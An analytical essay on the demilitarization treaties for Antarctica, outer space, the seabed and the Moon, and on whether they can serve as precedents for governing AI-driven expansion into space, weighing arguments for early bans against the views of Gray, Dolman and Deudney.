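# Demilitarization treaties for Antarctica, the seabed and outer space as precedents for peaceful expansion

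## The four treaties and what each one forbids

Between 1959 and 1979, states agreed on four treaties meant to keep some or all weapons out of places that few people had reached: Antarctica, outer space, the ocean floor, and the Moon and other bodies of the Solar System. The series began partly because the United States feared that the Soviet Union might soon put nuclear weapons in Antarctica (Musto 2019, *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*), and the later treaties borrowed from the earlier ones. On 22 September 1960, less than ten months after the Antarctic Treaty was signed, President Eisenhower proposed applying its principles to outer space, a link that Guido traces in *How the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 Influenced the Outer Space Treaty*. People who hope space will be settled peacefully look to these agreements as precedents because in each case states wrote the rules before there was much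 to fight over. The treaties use similar terms, but their bans differ considerably, so this section starts with the texts.

### Terms

Demilitarization bans all military measures in a place, including bases, manoeuvres and weapons tests. Denuclearization bans only nuclear weapons, often together with other weapons of mass destruction, and allows other military measures. Writers often use "demilitarization" loosely. For example, *International Law and the Preservation of the Ocean Space and Outer Space* (Dore, 1982) discusses the "demilitarization" of the seabed under a treaty that only denuclearized it.

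The same article describes how this difference divided the Soviet Union and the United States in 1969, when each put a draft seabed treaty before the disarmament conference in Geneva. The Soviet draft would have barred all military bases, structures and fortifications, because Moscow worried that a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction would leave room for a conventional arms race under the sea. The American draft covered only fixed nuclear weapons, other fixed weapons of mass destruction and their launching platforms. As a major naval power, the United States would not accept a ban on all military activity. Dore records that a joint draft in October 1969 followed the American position on this point.

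A non-armament treaty keeps weapons out of a place where none are yet stationed, rather than removing weapons already there. Its parties give up the option of stationing weapons there, but they have none to dismantle. In a March 1969 message quoted in the Atomic Archive's *Seabed Treaty (1971)*, President Nixon said that an agreement on the ocean floor would, like those on Antarctica and space, "prevent an arms race before it has a chance to start."

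All of the four treaties except the Antarctic Treaty use the phrase "weapons of mass destruction", but none defines it. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Outer Space Treaty at a Glance*, the phrase is commonly understood to include nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. It would presumably also cover anything of comparable effect. It would not cover an ordinary explosive warhead, a laser or a radio jammer. The term therefore excludes most counterspace weapons, a category that covers any way of disrupting, disabling or destroying satellites, from jamming to collision.

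The most troublesome phrase is "peaceful purposes". Some states read it as "non-military", which would exclude armed forces and their equipment except where a treaty allows them. Others read it as "non-aggressive", which permits any military use short of a threat or an attack. Only the second reading would allow a satellite that photographs missile bases for a defence ministry. The Antarctic Treaty settles the meaning by following the phrase with a ban on all military measures. In the Outer Space Treaty, the binding requirement of use "exclusively for peaceful purposes" covers only the Moon and other celestial bodies. For space as a whole, the phrase appears only as an aspiration in the preamble. The Arms Control Association notes that some analysts infer from the phrase's repetition that the treaty bars every type of weapon from space. That inference is hard to reconcile with the text, which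 names one class of weapons for space as a whole and applies a wider list of prohibitions only to celestial bodies.

### Antarctica

Twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959, and it entered into force on 23 June 1961. Article I reserves the continent for peaceful purposes only and prohibits, "inter alia, any measures of a military nature". It lists bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon as examples, but "inter alia" ("among other things") leaves the prohibition open-ended, so it also covers military measures that nobody had thought of in 1959. The article allows military personnel and equipment for scientific research or any other peaceful purpose, so an air force may fly supplies to a research station.

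The Antarctic Treaty does not mention nuclear weapons by name. Article I bans them along with all other weapons, and Article V also bans all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Article V closed a gap, because engineers in the 1950s hoped to use nuclear charges for excavation, and such a blast is arguably not a weapons test. Musto reports that Argentina pressed hardest for the wider wording and notes that peaceful nuclear energy remained lawful.

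Article IV deals with territory. Seven parties claim parts of Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. Some of the claims overlap, and other parties recognise none of them (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026). The treaty neither recognises nor cancels these claims, and no party gives up a claim by joining. While the treaty is in force, nothing a party does can strengthen or weaken a claim, and no one may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. This arrangement, the claims freeze, leaves all the existing claims in place. Guido makes the common mistake of describing it as a decision that no country could claim sovereignty over any part of the continent.

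Article VII grants the widest right of inspection in any of the four treaties. Observers have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas of Antarctica", including all stations, installations and equipment, and ships and aircraft loading or unloading there. Parties may also survey from the air. Each party must announce its expeditions and stations in advance, and any military personnel or equipment it plans to bring.

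Only the Consultative Parties, the states that take part in decisions, may send observers. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 29 of them among the 58 parties: the twelve original signatories and seventeen states that joined later, carried out substantial research in Antarctica and were accepted by every existing Consultative Party. Belarus, Canada and Türkiye all applied for consultative status at the May 2026 meeting in Hiroshima, and none received it.

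Two limits deserve notice. The treaty applies south of 60° South latitude, ice shelves included, but Article VI preserves every state's rights on the high seas within that area, and Musto reads the law of the sea as allowing nuclear-armed vessels to pass through. The strict regime is therefore one for land and ice. The other peculiarity concerns leaving. The treaty has no ordinary withdrawal clause. Since 1991 any Consultative Party has been able to call a review conference. If that conference approves an amendment and the amendment has not entered into force two years after the parties receive it, a party may give notice, which takes effect after two more years. A government set on leaving by this route would need a majority to approve an amendment and then at least four years of waiting. (A state that fails to ratify an amendment already in force for the Consultative Parties drops out automatically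 after two years.)

### Outer space

The *Treaty on Principles Governing the Activities of States*, known as the Outer Space Treaty, opened for signature on 27 January 1967 and entered into force that October. Article II, the non-appropriation rule, forbids states from acquiring any part of space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, "by claim of sovereignty, by means of ...". Drafting the treaty was easier than drafting its Antarctic predecessor because there were no existing claims to work around, only new ones to rule out.

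Article IV holds the arms control, and its two paragraphs cover different places. Under the first paragraph, parties undertake not to

- place nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit around the Earth,
- install them on celestial bodies, or
- station them in outer space in any other manner.

The last phrase covers a bomb orbiting the Moon or the Sun. A long-range missile with a nuclear warhead passes through space on its way to a target without entering orbit or being stationed there, and the Arms Control Association confirms that the treaty does not ban such launches. The paragraph also does not ban conventional weapons in orbit or ground-based weapons aimed at space. The Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 separately bans nuclear test explosions in space.

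The second paragraph applies only to the Moon and other celestial bodies. It requires exclusively peaceful use and forbids military bases, installations and fortifications, the testing of any type of weapon, and military manoeuvres. It makes an exception for military personnel engaged in research. The wording comes almost directly from the Antarctic Treaty, but the drafters left out "inter alia" and "any measures of a military nature", so the list of prohibitions is closed. A military activity that is not on the list, such as a soldier on the Moon watching satellites with a research telescope, may or may not break the treaty, depending on which reading of "peaceful purposes" one accepts.

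Article XII opens all stations, installations, equipment and space vehicles on the Moon and other celestial bodies to representatives of other parties, on a reciprocal basis and with reasonable advance notice. The United States had wanted inspection on the Antarctic model. The Soviet Union objected that unannounced visits would be unsafe, and according to Musto that argument prevailed. The treaty gives no right to inspect objects in orbit. The closest provision is Article X, under which a state may ask to observe the flight of another's space objects, on terms the two must then negotiate. Otherwise, a government that suspects a violation has only its national technical means, which are its own satellites, radars and other sensors for monitoring compliance.

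Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for what its companies and other private bodies do in space, and requires it to authorise and supervise them, so a government cannot avoid the ban by hiring a contractor. Leaving the treaty is simpler than leaving the Antarctic Treaty. A party gives written notice, without having to state reasons, and its withdrawal takes effect a year later.

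### The seabed

The *Seabed Treaty* opened for signature on 11 February 1971 and entered into force in May 1972. In Article I the parties agree not to "emplant or emplace" nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction on or beneath the ocean floor, or any structures, launching installations or other facilities specifically designed to store, test or use them. The ban applies only to what is fixed to the seabed, so it does not cover a submarine carrying nuclear missiles through the water above. It also does not cover conventional mines or listening devices.

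The ban applies in full beyond twelve nautical miles from the coast. Inside that line, the coastal state is exempt, while other states remain bound except beneath its territorial waters. For example, a country with a three-mile territorial sea may put nuclear mines on its own seabed out to the twelve-mile line, but a foreign navy may not do so between miles three and twelve. Under the innermost three miles the treaty does not apply to any state, so the country could host an ally's weapons there.

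Article III gives every party the right to verify "through observations" what others are doing on the seabed beyond the coastal zone, provided the observer does not interfere. It does not give observers the right to enter an installation. If doubts remain, the states concerned must consult, then notify the other parties and cooperate on any further procedures they can agree on, which may include inspection. As a last step, a party may take the matter to the UN Security Council. If an object's owner still cannot be identified after the party with doubts has asked the states of the region, that party may inspect the object and must invite those states to take part. Parties may use their own equipment or accept another's help, which accommodates the many countries that cannot reach the deep ocean floor themselves.

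Article IV of the treaty deliberately leaves all claims to coastal waters and continental shelves unchanged. A state can withdraw by giving three months' notice to the other parties and the Security Council, with a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have endangered its supreme interests. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether such events have occurred.

### The Moon and the other bodies of the Solar System

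The UN General Assembly's *Agreement Governing the Activities of States on the Moon* (1979), usually called the Moon Agreement, tightens the rules of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. Article 1 also applies the agreement to the other celestial bodies of the Solar System, except the Earth, unless states agree on special rules for one of them. It defines "moon" to include orbits around the Moon and trajectories to or around it.

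Article 3 of the Moon Agreement repeats the Outer Space Treaty's bans on weapons of mass destruction, bases, weapons tests and manoeuvres. Unlike the older treaty, it also bans any threat or use of force or other hostile act on the Moon, and any use of the Moon to commit or threaten such an act against the Earth, spacecraft or their crews. If the wide definition of the Moon in Article 1 applies to all of Article 3, the ban on weapons tests also covers lunar orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty bans only weapons of mass destruction.

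The economic provisions are more novel. Article 11 declares the Moon and its natural resources the common heritage of mankind. Under this principle, a place's resources belong to everyone, and states should manage and share them through an international regime. No state, organisation, company or person may own the surface, the subsurface or resources still in the ground. The parties commit to setting up the regime when exploitation "is about to become feasible". Its purposes must include sharing the benefits equitably, with special consideration for developing countries and countries that contributed to exploration.

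Under Article 15 of the Moon Agreement, each party may check that the others are complying and, after giving reasonable notice, visit any of their vehicles and installations on the Moon. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 made such visits conditional on reciprocity, but the Moon Agreement does not. Its terms are stronger than the older treaty's on nearly every point, but it binds very few states. On 1 January 2025 it had 17 parties, compared with 116 for the Outer Space Treaty, according to the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space's *Status of International Agreements relating to activities in outer space* (2025). None of the leading space powers has ratified it.

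### The treaties side by side

The table has a row for each of the two paragraphs of Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. The party counts are the latest available for each treaty, but the count for the Seabed Treaty is old.

| Treaty | Area covered | Weapons and activities banned | Rule on territory | Right of inspection | Way out | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty (1959) | South of 60° S, ice shelves included; high-seas rights preserved | Every military measure, including all weapons tests; all nuclear explosions | Claims freeze | Consultative Parties only: anywhere, at any time | Only through the amendment procedure | 58 (August 2026) |
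| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Art. IV, first paragraph | All of outer space | Stationing of weapons of mass destruction | Non-appropriation | None in orbit or open space | One year's notice | 116 (January 2025) |
| Outer Space Treaty (1967), Art. IV, second paragraph | The Moon and other celestial bodies | Bases, installations, fortifications, manoeuvres, tests of any weapon | Non-appropriation | All parties, with notice and on a basis of reciprocity | One year's notice | 116 (January 2025) |
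| Seabed Treaty (1971) | Ocean floor beyond 12 miles; partly within | Weapons of mass destruction fixed to the seabed, and facilities for them | Leaves all claims as they were | All parties may observe; entry generally needs agreement | Three months' notice, with reasons | 94 (May 2014) |
| Moon Agreement (1979) | The Moon and other bodies of the Solar System except Earth, with orbits and trajectories | As in the Outer Space Treaty, plus any threat or hostile act | Non-appropriation and common heritage | All parties, with notice | One year's notice | 17 (January 2025) |

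Only Antarctica is fully demilitarized, in the sense that its treaty excludes military measures as such. Celestial bodies come close. Comparisons of the treaties sometimes blur the distinction between these bodies and the space between them. *Policies for Scientific Exploration and Environmental Protection* (Race, 2011), for example, places Article I of the Antarctic Treaty and Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty under the single heading "No Military Activities or Bases". That heading is fair for the surface of the Moon or Mars but misleading for the space between celestial bodies.

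A launcher for conventional missiles would be illegal in Antarctica, and on the Moon it would be a forbidden military installation. But it could stand on the ocean floor without breaching the Seabed Treaty, and it could orbit the Earth or drift between the Earth and Mars without breaching Article IV of the Outer Space Treaty. If it carried nuclear warheads, it would also be banned from the seabed (outside the coastal exceptions), Earth orbit and interplanetary space. Article IV therefore bans weapons of mass destruction, but no other weapons, from the space between celestial bodies, where a spacefaring economy would keep most of its ships and satellites.

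### AI-driven expansion

AI-driven expansion means the building of industry and settlements beyond Earth mainly by AI systems and robots, possibly far faster than humans could do it. Researchers who expect it to be fast point first to human limits. A crew needs air, water, food, shielding and usually a way home, while a machine needs power and spare parts. Engineers take decades to raise and train, but an operator can copy a capable AI system onto as many computers as are available. A radio signal takes roughly three to twenty-two minutes to reach Mars, so robots that make their own decisions avoid the long waits of robots steered from Earth. But these researchers expect most of the acceleration to come from machines that build more machines out of local rock and sunlight. If an automated plant on the Moon doubled its capacity every year, it would be about a thousand times its original size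 after ten years and a million times after twenty, with few further launches from Earth. Nobody has yet built a plant that can copy itself, and the forecast depends heavily on the doubling time, since at ten years per doubling the same thousandfold growth would take a century.

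## The case for banning weapons before anyone arrives

States should find it easier to keep weapons out of a place before any of them has put weapons there. This argument for early bans holds however fast space fills up. Eisenhower (1960), in his *Address Before the 15th General Assembly of the United Nations*, said that no country had yet developed vested interests in space and that "barriers to agreement are now lower than they will ever be again." He warned that within a few years it might be too late. As an example of a lost chance, he cited the Soviet Union's rejection of a 1946 American offer to place atomic energy under international control.

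The 1946 episode supports Eisenhower's case more strongly than he acknowledged. Only the United States had atomic bombs that year, and under its plan it would have kept them until the controls were working. Soviet leaders had to decide whether to trust a promise from a rival that was already armed. In September 1960 neither side had a nuclear weapon in orbit, so a ban would have left them equal there.

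Those who favour early bans give four reasons. No military service or industry is yet arguing for the weapons. Inspectors can verify a complete ban more easily than a limit. Each agreement makes the next one easier to reach. And no state knows which states would gain from arming.

### Interests and inspection

Once a weapon enters service, people come to depend on it. Crews train on it, officers build careers around it, companies hold contracts to maintain it, and legislators represent people who work for those companies. A government that wants to give the weapon up has to overcome their opposition and then persuade its rival to do the same. With a non-armament treaty, it doesn't face that opposition at home.

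The early negotiations fit this account. TIME reported in December 1959 that twelve governments had settled the Antarctic Treaty in seven weeks, and that the absence of military bases had made this easier. Ten years later, Gerard Smith pressed the White House for authority to propose a seabed treaty. In his *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1969), he argued that the seabed was the only subject before the Geneva disarmament conference that "appears to be negotiable". But both cases would also fit if states were only giving up weapons they did not want.

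A treaty that both sides could verify would spare them the cost of weapons, yet few such treaties exist. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), a paper on the race to build advanced AI, describes the explanation that the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave in 2020. A state must show its rival enough to prove that it is complying, but what it shows may help the rival attack it. To verify a limit of 100 missiles, for example, inspectors have to find and count them all, so they also learn where to aim. Under a complete ban, a single launcher proves a violation, and a complying state has no weapons in the area covered whose secrets an inspector could learn.

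Only complete bans have that advantage. In Earth orbit, where the Outer Space Treaty forbids nuclear weapons but permits most other military equipment, a government might have to open a lawful spy satellite to a rival to prove that it carries no warhead. In the seabed talks, according to Musto, American negotiators argued that a ban limited to weapons of mass destruction would be easier to enforce than full demilitarization. They had a point about the ocean floor, because navies already used listening devices there and a full ban would have forced them to expose or remove them. The inspection argument therefore works best for a complete military ban in a place that is still empty.

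### Antarctica as a model for later treaties

Antarctica is also the main evidence that one agreement makes the next easier. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic arms control as past precedent*, drew on American, Australian and UN archives and found that US officials at first justified the Antarctic provisions as an isolated case. As the leading nuclear power, the United States did not want to accept rules in Antarctica that other governments could cite against it elsewhere. The Eisenhower administration liked Antarctica partly because it was so remote that a treaty there seemed unlikely to affect wider disarmament talks.

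Other negotiators soon saw the treaty as a model. Argentina's delegation praised its "principles and precedents of historical significance" in the nuclear field, and South Africa's hoped it could help free the rest of the world from the threat of war. TIME quoted a Soviet embassy statement that called the agreement a good example for other regions, and reported that Howard Beale, the Australian ambassador, had suggested applying it to outer space. Even Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, changed his mind and told Congress that the treaty set a precedent for disarmament and for the law of space. He added that the United States would lose credibility if it rejected the treaty while calling for verified arms control elsewhere.

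The later treaties followed the general idea of the Antarctic Treaty but copied few of its provisions. The Soviet Union kept inspection without notice out of the Outer Space Treaty, and the United States kept full demilitarization out of the Seabed Treaty. In 1960 Eisenhower had asked for a bar on sovereignty claims, a ban on stationing weapons of mass destruction in space, and advance UN verification of every launch. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 contains both prohibitions but no launch verification. Latin American diplomats, whose governments agreed a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967, dismissed the Antarctic example altogether as a rule for a land "of eternal snow", of little use to a populated continent.

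The Arctic, where the idea came too late, offers a rough comparison. In 1959 an American editorial proposed extending the Antarctic arrangement there, and a former New Zealand disarmament minister has since called for the same thing. Neither proposal has succeeded. Musto notes that Russian and American nuclear submarines have patrolled Arctic waters for decades, which is the obstacle supporters of early bans would predict. But both countries also have territory in the region, and that alone might have prevented a treaty even if negotiations had started before the submarines arrived.

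American records show that the United States accepted arms control in Antarctica partly because it did not expect to set a precedent. A government that expects one ban to lead to another has a reason to refuse the first if it would dislike the second. Precedents can also count against a proposal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on treaty design, points out that states may trust conditions that have worked before and distrust those that have failed. On that reasoning, the long record of compliance in Antarctica makes the next treaty easier to negotiate, while any breach of the Outer Space Treaty makes it harder.

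### A worked example: not knowing who will lead

The remaining reason concerns uncertainty, and a small calculation shows how it works. The numbers are an illustration and do not estimate anything.

Two states are deciding whether to arm in a place that neither has reached. If there is no ban, both will arm. One will end up ahead, which is worth +10 to it, and the other behind, which is worth −10. Arming costs each side 2 whatever happens. A ban is worth 0 to both. A side with a chance p of ending up ahead therefore expects this from arming:

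10p − 10(1 − p) − 2 = 20p − 12

The result is below 0, and the side prefers the ban, when p, its chance of leading, is under 0.6. The other side's chance of leading is 1 − p, which is under 0.6 when p is above 0.4. Both sides therefore want the ban only when p is between 0.4 and 0.6.

At even odds, each side expects to lose 2 by arming, so both sign. At p = 0.7, the likely leader expects to gain 2 and refuses, while its rival expects to lose 6 and would sign. The range of odds at which both would sign widens as arming gets more expensive. If arming cost each side 4, both would prefer the ban for any p between 0.3 and 0.7. If arming were free, there would be no odds at which both strictly preferred a ban.

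With compensation, both sides could accept some deals outside the window. At p = 0.7, the weaker side could offer the stronger one 3 to sign. The stronger side would then have 3 instead of an expected 2, and the weaker side would lose 3 instead of an expected 6.

The calculation is simplified in two ways that favour the ban. First, it assumes that both sides agree on p, but governments often overrate themselves. If each believed it had a 65% chance of leading, both would refuse a ban even though the true odds were 50%. Second, it covers the decision to sign but not the decision to keep complying. Suppose both sides sign at even odds, and ten years later it becomes clear that one of them would win an arms race. Arming is now worth 8 to that side, and the ban is still worth 0. If the ban survives, there must be another reason, such as inspectors who would expose a breach, a rival ready to respond,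 or the lack of any domestic lobby for the weapons.

Near the Earth, some of the uncertainty has already gone. *The long shadow of the nuclear age on space security governance*, from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), defends acting before dangerous habits become entrenched, but notes that nuclear-armed states rely on satellites to very different degrees. A rule against interfering with the satellites that support nuclear command and early warning would help the most dependent states most, and every government negotiating it can work that out.

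### Agreeing rules for space before advanced AI

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, who write for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the arrival of advanced AI, have revived the argument with much larger stakes. In *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026), Moorhouse imagines the United States and China on the eve of an intelligence explosion, a period of extremely fast progress in which AI systems speed up AI research. Each power controls 10 units of resources. Without a deal, one of them will gain a decisive lead and end up with 10,000 units, while the other will fall to 1. With a deal, each gets 5,000.

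Moorhouse assumes that both powers value each tenfold increase equally, so going from 1 unit to 10 matters as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. On that assumption, an even-odds gamble between 1 unit and 10,000 is worth the same as a guaranteed 100, which is two tenfold steps from each outcome. An even split gives each power fifty times that amount, and both prefer it to the gamble as long as the chance of an American win is between about 8% and 92%.

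This window is much wider than the 0.4 to 0.6 of the worked example because the two calculations assign different values to winning. In the worked example, a win is exactly as good as a loss is bad. In Moorhouse's model, a power that is sure of 5,000 units benefits little from another 5,000 but would be much worse off with only 1. Governments may well think that way about wealth. But a government that mainly wants to stay ahead of its rival would not, and the narrower window is probably the better guide for weapons.

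Moorhouse's model also gives both powers a reason to agree early. The gain from a deal is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each side has received just enough to match its gamble. That is 98% of the total at even odds, 60% when one side has a 90% chance of winning, and about 9% when it has a 99% chance. If the odds start even, any news that moves them shrinks the gain, so both powers should expect to have less to share later. Moorhouse proves that the same holds on average from any starting odds, and concludes that such deals are made early or not at all.

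Moorhouse had applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Space governance*, a guide first published in 2022 by the careers charity 80,000 Hours. He suggests that arms control may be easier if nobody has yet built or tested the weapon. He also thinks states might agree more readily about the distant future than about next year's asteroid mining. Any one nation is less likely than humanity to exist in the far future, so its diplomats have less to lose by being generous and can use their votes to show goodwill. Moorhouse admits that this may not hold in practice. Governments that give their votes so readily may also abandon the agreement once it requires them to give something up.

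In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) explain why a weapons ban would not be enough. Less than a billionth of the Sun's output reaches the Earth, so whoever first built large-scale industry in space could turn a temporary technical lead into lasting dominance without attacking anyone. They compare this to Russia, which expanded its territory fifty-fold between the mid-1500s and 1900, helped by better military technology. They argue that other countries would be more likely to intervene while they still could if international law clearly forbade such a grab in space.

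Their proposals, which MacAskill develops further in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), therefore mostly concern resources:

- States could restrict the ownership or use of space resources, by an outright ban, by requiring multilateral approval, or by a looser norm.
- The restrictions could lie dormant until a trigger, such as the start of an intelligence explosion or the growth of the space economy to 1% of the Earth's.
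- Missions beyond the Solar System could require broad international consent, or be lawful only for science.

MacAskill thinks a government could add a clause of the last kind to a new space treaty without much resistance, since hardly anyone thinks such travel is a pressing issue. The same indifference hinders the other proposals, because governments that think rapid expansion is very unlikely do not discuss how to govern it. MacAskill and Moorhouse want the work to start anyway. In 2025 they expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they noted that the Outer Space Treaty had by then lasted almost sixty years nearly unchanged. MacAskill says the proposals are unvetted and expects some to be mistaken or even harmful.

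### Whether early rules fix bad terms for good

A rule that lasts sixty years has drawbacks as well as benefits if its drafters understood little about its subject. Moorhouse treats this as the main objection to early deals and illustrates it with the vouchers that the Russian government gave every citizen in the 1990s, each representing a share of national wealth. Most people sold theirs almost immediately for very little, and a small group of insiders ended up with enormous fortunes. A state that bargains away its claims in space today could be making the same mistake. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to allow agreements that enforce themselves indefinitely, even after all the parties regret them, which would make such mistakes more serious.

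MacAskill replies that early rules should be explicitly temporary. A new law or institution would lapse after a set period, such as twenty years, unless its members renewed it. He cites Thomas Jefferson, who held that every constitution and law naturally expires after nineteen years. His modern example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its members started with interim agreements, began negotiating permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. According to MacAskill, the temporary start helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

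Moorhouse points out a serious weakness of expiry dates. By the time of renewal, one party may have become strong enough to dictate the new terms. If both expect this, they may spend the agreement's last years competing to be the stronger party, and it may collapse before it expires. In the worked example, a ban signed when the odds are even, but which lapses once the leader is known, would end just when the weaker side needed it.

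The Antarctic Treaty's review clause is a better design than an expiry clause. Moorhouse suggests that providing for a review after thirty years may have made the agreement possible, since the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would prove. But the treaty does not lapse at the review, which favors states that want to keep the ban, because a state that has pulled ahead cannot end it just by waiting, as it could under an expiry clause.

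The review clause looks like the better choice for weapons. Governments can lift a mistaken ban later, but weapons already in place gain supporters who resist removing them, which is what early bans are meant to prevent. The choice is harder for resources, because a bad division also creates owners who will fight to keep what they have, and a long-lasting rule would protect them.

Even a weapons ban can turn out to prohibit something useful. A nuclear explosive might someday be the best way to deflect an asteroid headed for the Earth, and the Outer Space Treaty arguably forbids keeping one ready in space. But according to 80,000 Hours' guide, equipment that can steer an asteroid away from the Earth can also steer one towards it. A review clause would let states permit a nuclear device for deflecting asteroids, under joint control, without allowing nuclear weapons in space more generally.

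## Two rival views: bans follow interests, and expansion itself breeds war

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992) that governments limit their arms only after they have stopped wanting to fight each other. He therefore disagreed with supporters of early bans, who expect a promise made before a weapon is useful to hold once it is. The political scientist Daniel Deudney thinks arms control can work among people who share a planet, but he expects large settlements beyond the Earth to undo it. He therefore wants to restrain the settlement of space as well as the weapons in it.

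### Gray and Dolman: states give up what they do not want

Gray's paradox, which Bauer attributes to "hard realists" in *Post-Cold War Control of Conventional Arms*, is that arms control is impossible when needed and unnecessary when possible. Governments that expect to fight each other want whatever would help them win, so they reject any limit that matters, or sign it and cheat. Governments on good terms could agree to almost any limit, but it would change little.

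In the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control Does Not Control Arms* (1993), Gray recalled that the Eastern Roman Emperor Marcian banned the export of weapons to the barbarians in 455. Gray saw the same policy in the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 and the missile export controls of 1987. He wrote that politics and greed had always made such controls partial and temporary, because the main danger lies in the motives for acquiring and using weapons.

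The United States and the Soviet Union were hostile when they signed the Antarctic, Outer Space and Seabed treaties, so a follower of Gray has to explain why they signed. The obvious answer is that neither wanted the weapons it gave up. Gerard Smith's remark in 1969 that the seabed was the only subject that looked negotiable fits this explanation.

Gray's followers add that the side that complies with a treaty suffers most. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence research group, argues that Washington avoids acting on violations to protect the negotiating process. Trachtenberg (2025), in *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, blames an American habit of assuming that opponents share American goals. If both are right, a ban on a useful weapon is worse than no ban, because it disarms only the side that obeys it.

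Everett Dolman, who has taught strategy to American air force officers, drew the most drastic conclusion for space. His *Astropolitik* (2002) applies earlier strategists' reasoning about straits and coaling stations to orbits. Dolman considers low Earth orbit the most important because traffic to anywhere further out has to pass through it, so whoever holds it can decide who else gets past. According to the study notes *Everett Dolman, Astropolitik* on the SAASS Comps Prep Wiki, he proposed that the United States leave the present treaty regime, seize military control of low Earth orbit, and set up a national agency to coordinate its space efforts. Burris (2013), an American air force major, called this a "disquieting nostrum" in reply to a 2012 article in which Dolman predicted a war with China over the control of space. Burris objected that Dolman read history only through the theories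 that already implied the answer.

Dolman partly disagrees with Gray about the effect of the Outer Space Treaty. According to an anonymous online summary of *Astropolitik*, he claims that the two superpowers used the treaty regime to deny space to each other, and that it now holds back development. A treaty that only recorded indifference could not hold anything back, and there would be little reason to leave it. In arguing for withdrawal, Dolman therefore assumes that the treaty has some effect, at least on the United States.

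If this view is right, a ban should last while the weapon has no military value. Soon after the weapon acquires some, a party should break the ban, leave it, or get the same effect with something the text permits. Testing this requires dating the weapon's military value from evidence other than the breach itself, such as a working prototype or a request from an armed service. Otherwise the claim cannot be proved wrong, because whether a state wanted the weapon would be inferred from whether it complied. *Cold War Treaties in a New World* (2017) put the "inevitable end" of the Antarctic and Outer Space treaty systems in its subtitle, and named military conflict, rival territorial claims and private commercial interest as the likely causes. Both treaties are still in force nine years later, but the forecast is hard to test because it gave no date.

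### Fear of being second

The paradox leaves out governments that do not want a weapon for its own sake but fear that a rival will get it. A calculation, again with invented numbers, shows why these governments matter.

Two states must each decide whether to put a weapon in orbit. If neither does, both score 0. A state that arms alone pays more than it gains and scores −1. If both arm, each scores −3. A state that stays unarmed while its rival arms scores −10. Both would be happiest with no weapons at all. But a state that thinks its rival will arm with probability q expects these results:

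- from staying unarmed, −10q
- from arming, −(1 − q) − 3q = −1 − 2q

Staying unarmed is better only while the suspicion, q, is below 12.5%. At 20%, the state expects −2 from restraint and −1.4 from arming, so it arms. If a treaty with inspectors lowers the suspicion to 5%, the state expects −0.5 from restraint and −1.1 from arming, so it stays unarmed, even though it values each outcome the same as before.

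Now suppose arming alone is worth +2 instead of −1. The state then expects 2 − 5q from arming, which is better than the −10q it expects from staying unarmed, whatever q is. Only a penalty could keep this state unarmed, because reassurance would not change its choice. Gray's argument is sound for rivals of this sort. If he made a mistake, it was to treat all hostile powers as if they were in this position. American officials who promoted the Antarctic Treaty partly because they feared Soviet nuclear weapons there look more like the nervous state than the greedy one.

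Restraint may also improve the politics that Gray thought had to improve first. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* answers the paradox by arguing that arms control and political relations reinforce each other, so either can start the process. It adds that this is harder now because it must involve several nuclear powers of unequal strength instead of two. Arms Control Wonk (2018) replies more bluntly that many critics who say arms control failed when it was most needed had opposed it at the time. That is a fair point about the critics, but it does not show that the agreements would have worked.

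Others accept much of Gray's diagnosis but reject the cure. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call the treaty a weak legal instrument that depends on goodwill, without real enforcement or any means of settling disputes for good, but they still consider it the best option so far. The calculation above also shows a problem with Dolman's alternative, since a state that announces its plan to seize low Earth orbit raises every rival's q to nearly 1.

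### Deudney: settlement outgrows restraint

According to Crawford's *Brightening the Skies* (2022), Deudney's *Dark Skies* (2020) sorts plans for space into three groups. Deudney opposes military programmes. He favours science and anything that protects the Earth, including satellites that monitor the environment and check arms agreements. He disagrees with most space enthusiasts about the third group, which covers colonies, mining and large structures in space. He considers these as dangerous as military expansion, and perhaps more so in the long run.

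Deudney reasons from the way geography shapes politics. He argues that more territory and stronger machines are safe only if the institutions that restrain their use grow to match. Humanity has not managed this on Earth, even though distances are short, people depend on each other and a large war would ruin everyone. He sees no reason to expect better from societies on separate worlds. Competition for good sites and resources would give them ordinary reasons to fight. Life in different gravity and under different skies, perhaps with genetic engineering, would slowly make them different kinds of people.

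The homes of these societies would also be hard to defend. Fenwick (2022), in *Summary of and thoughts on "Dark Skies" by Daniel Deudney*, notes that Earth has a deep gravity well. A defender's rocket must reach about 11 kilometres a second to escape the planet, while an object falling from far away gains that speed from gravity alone. A settlement in a pressurised shell, by contrast, is easy to leave but also easy to puncture. Such vulnerability can make people careful, but it can also persuade them that whoever strikes first will prevent the other side from striking back.

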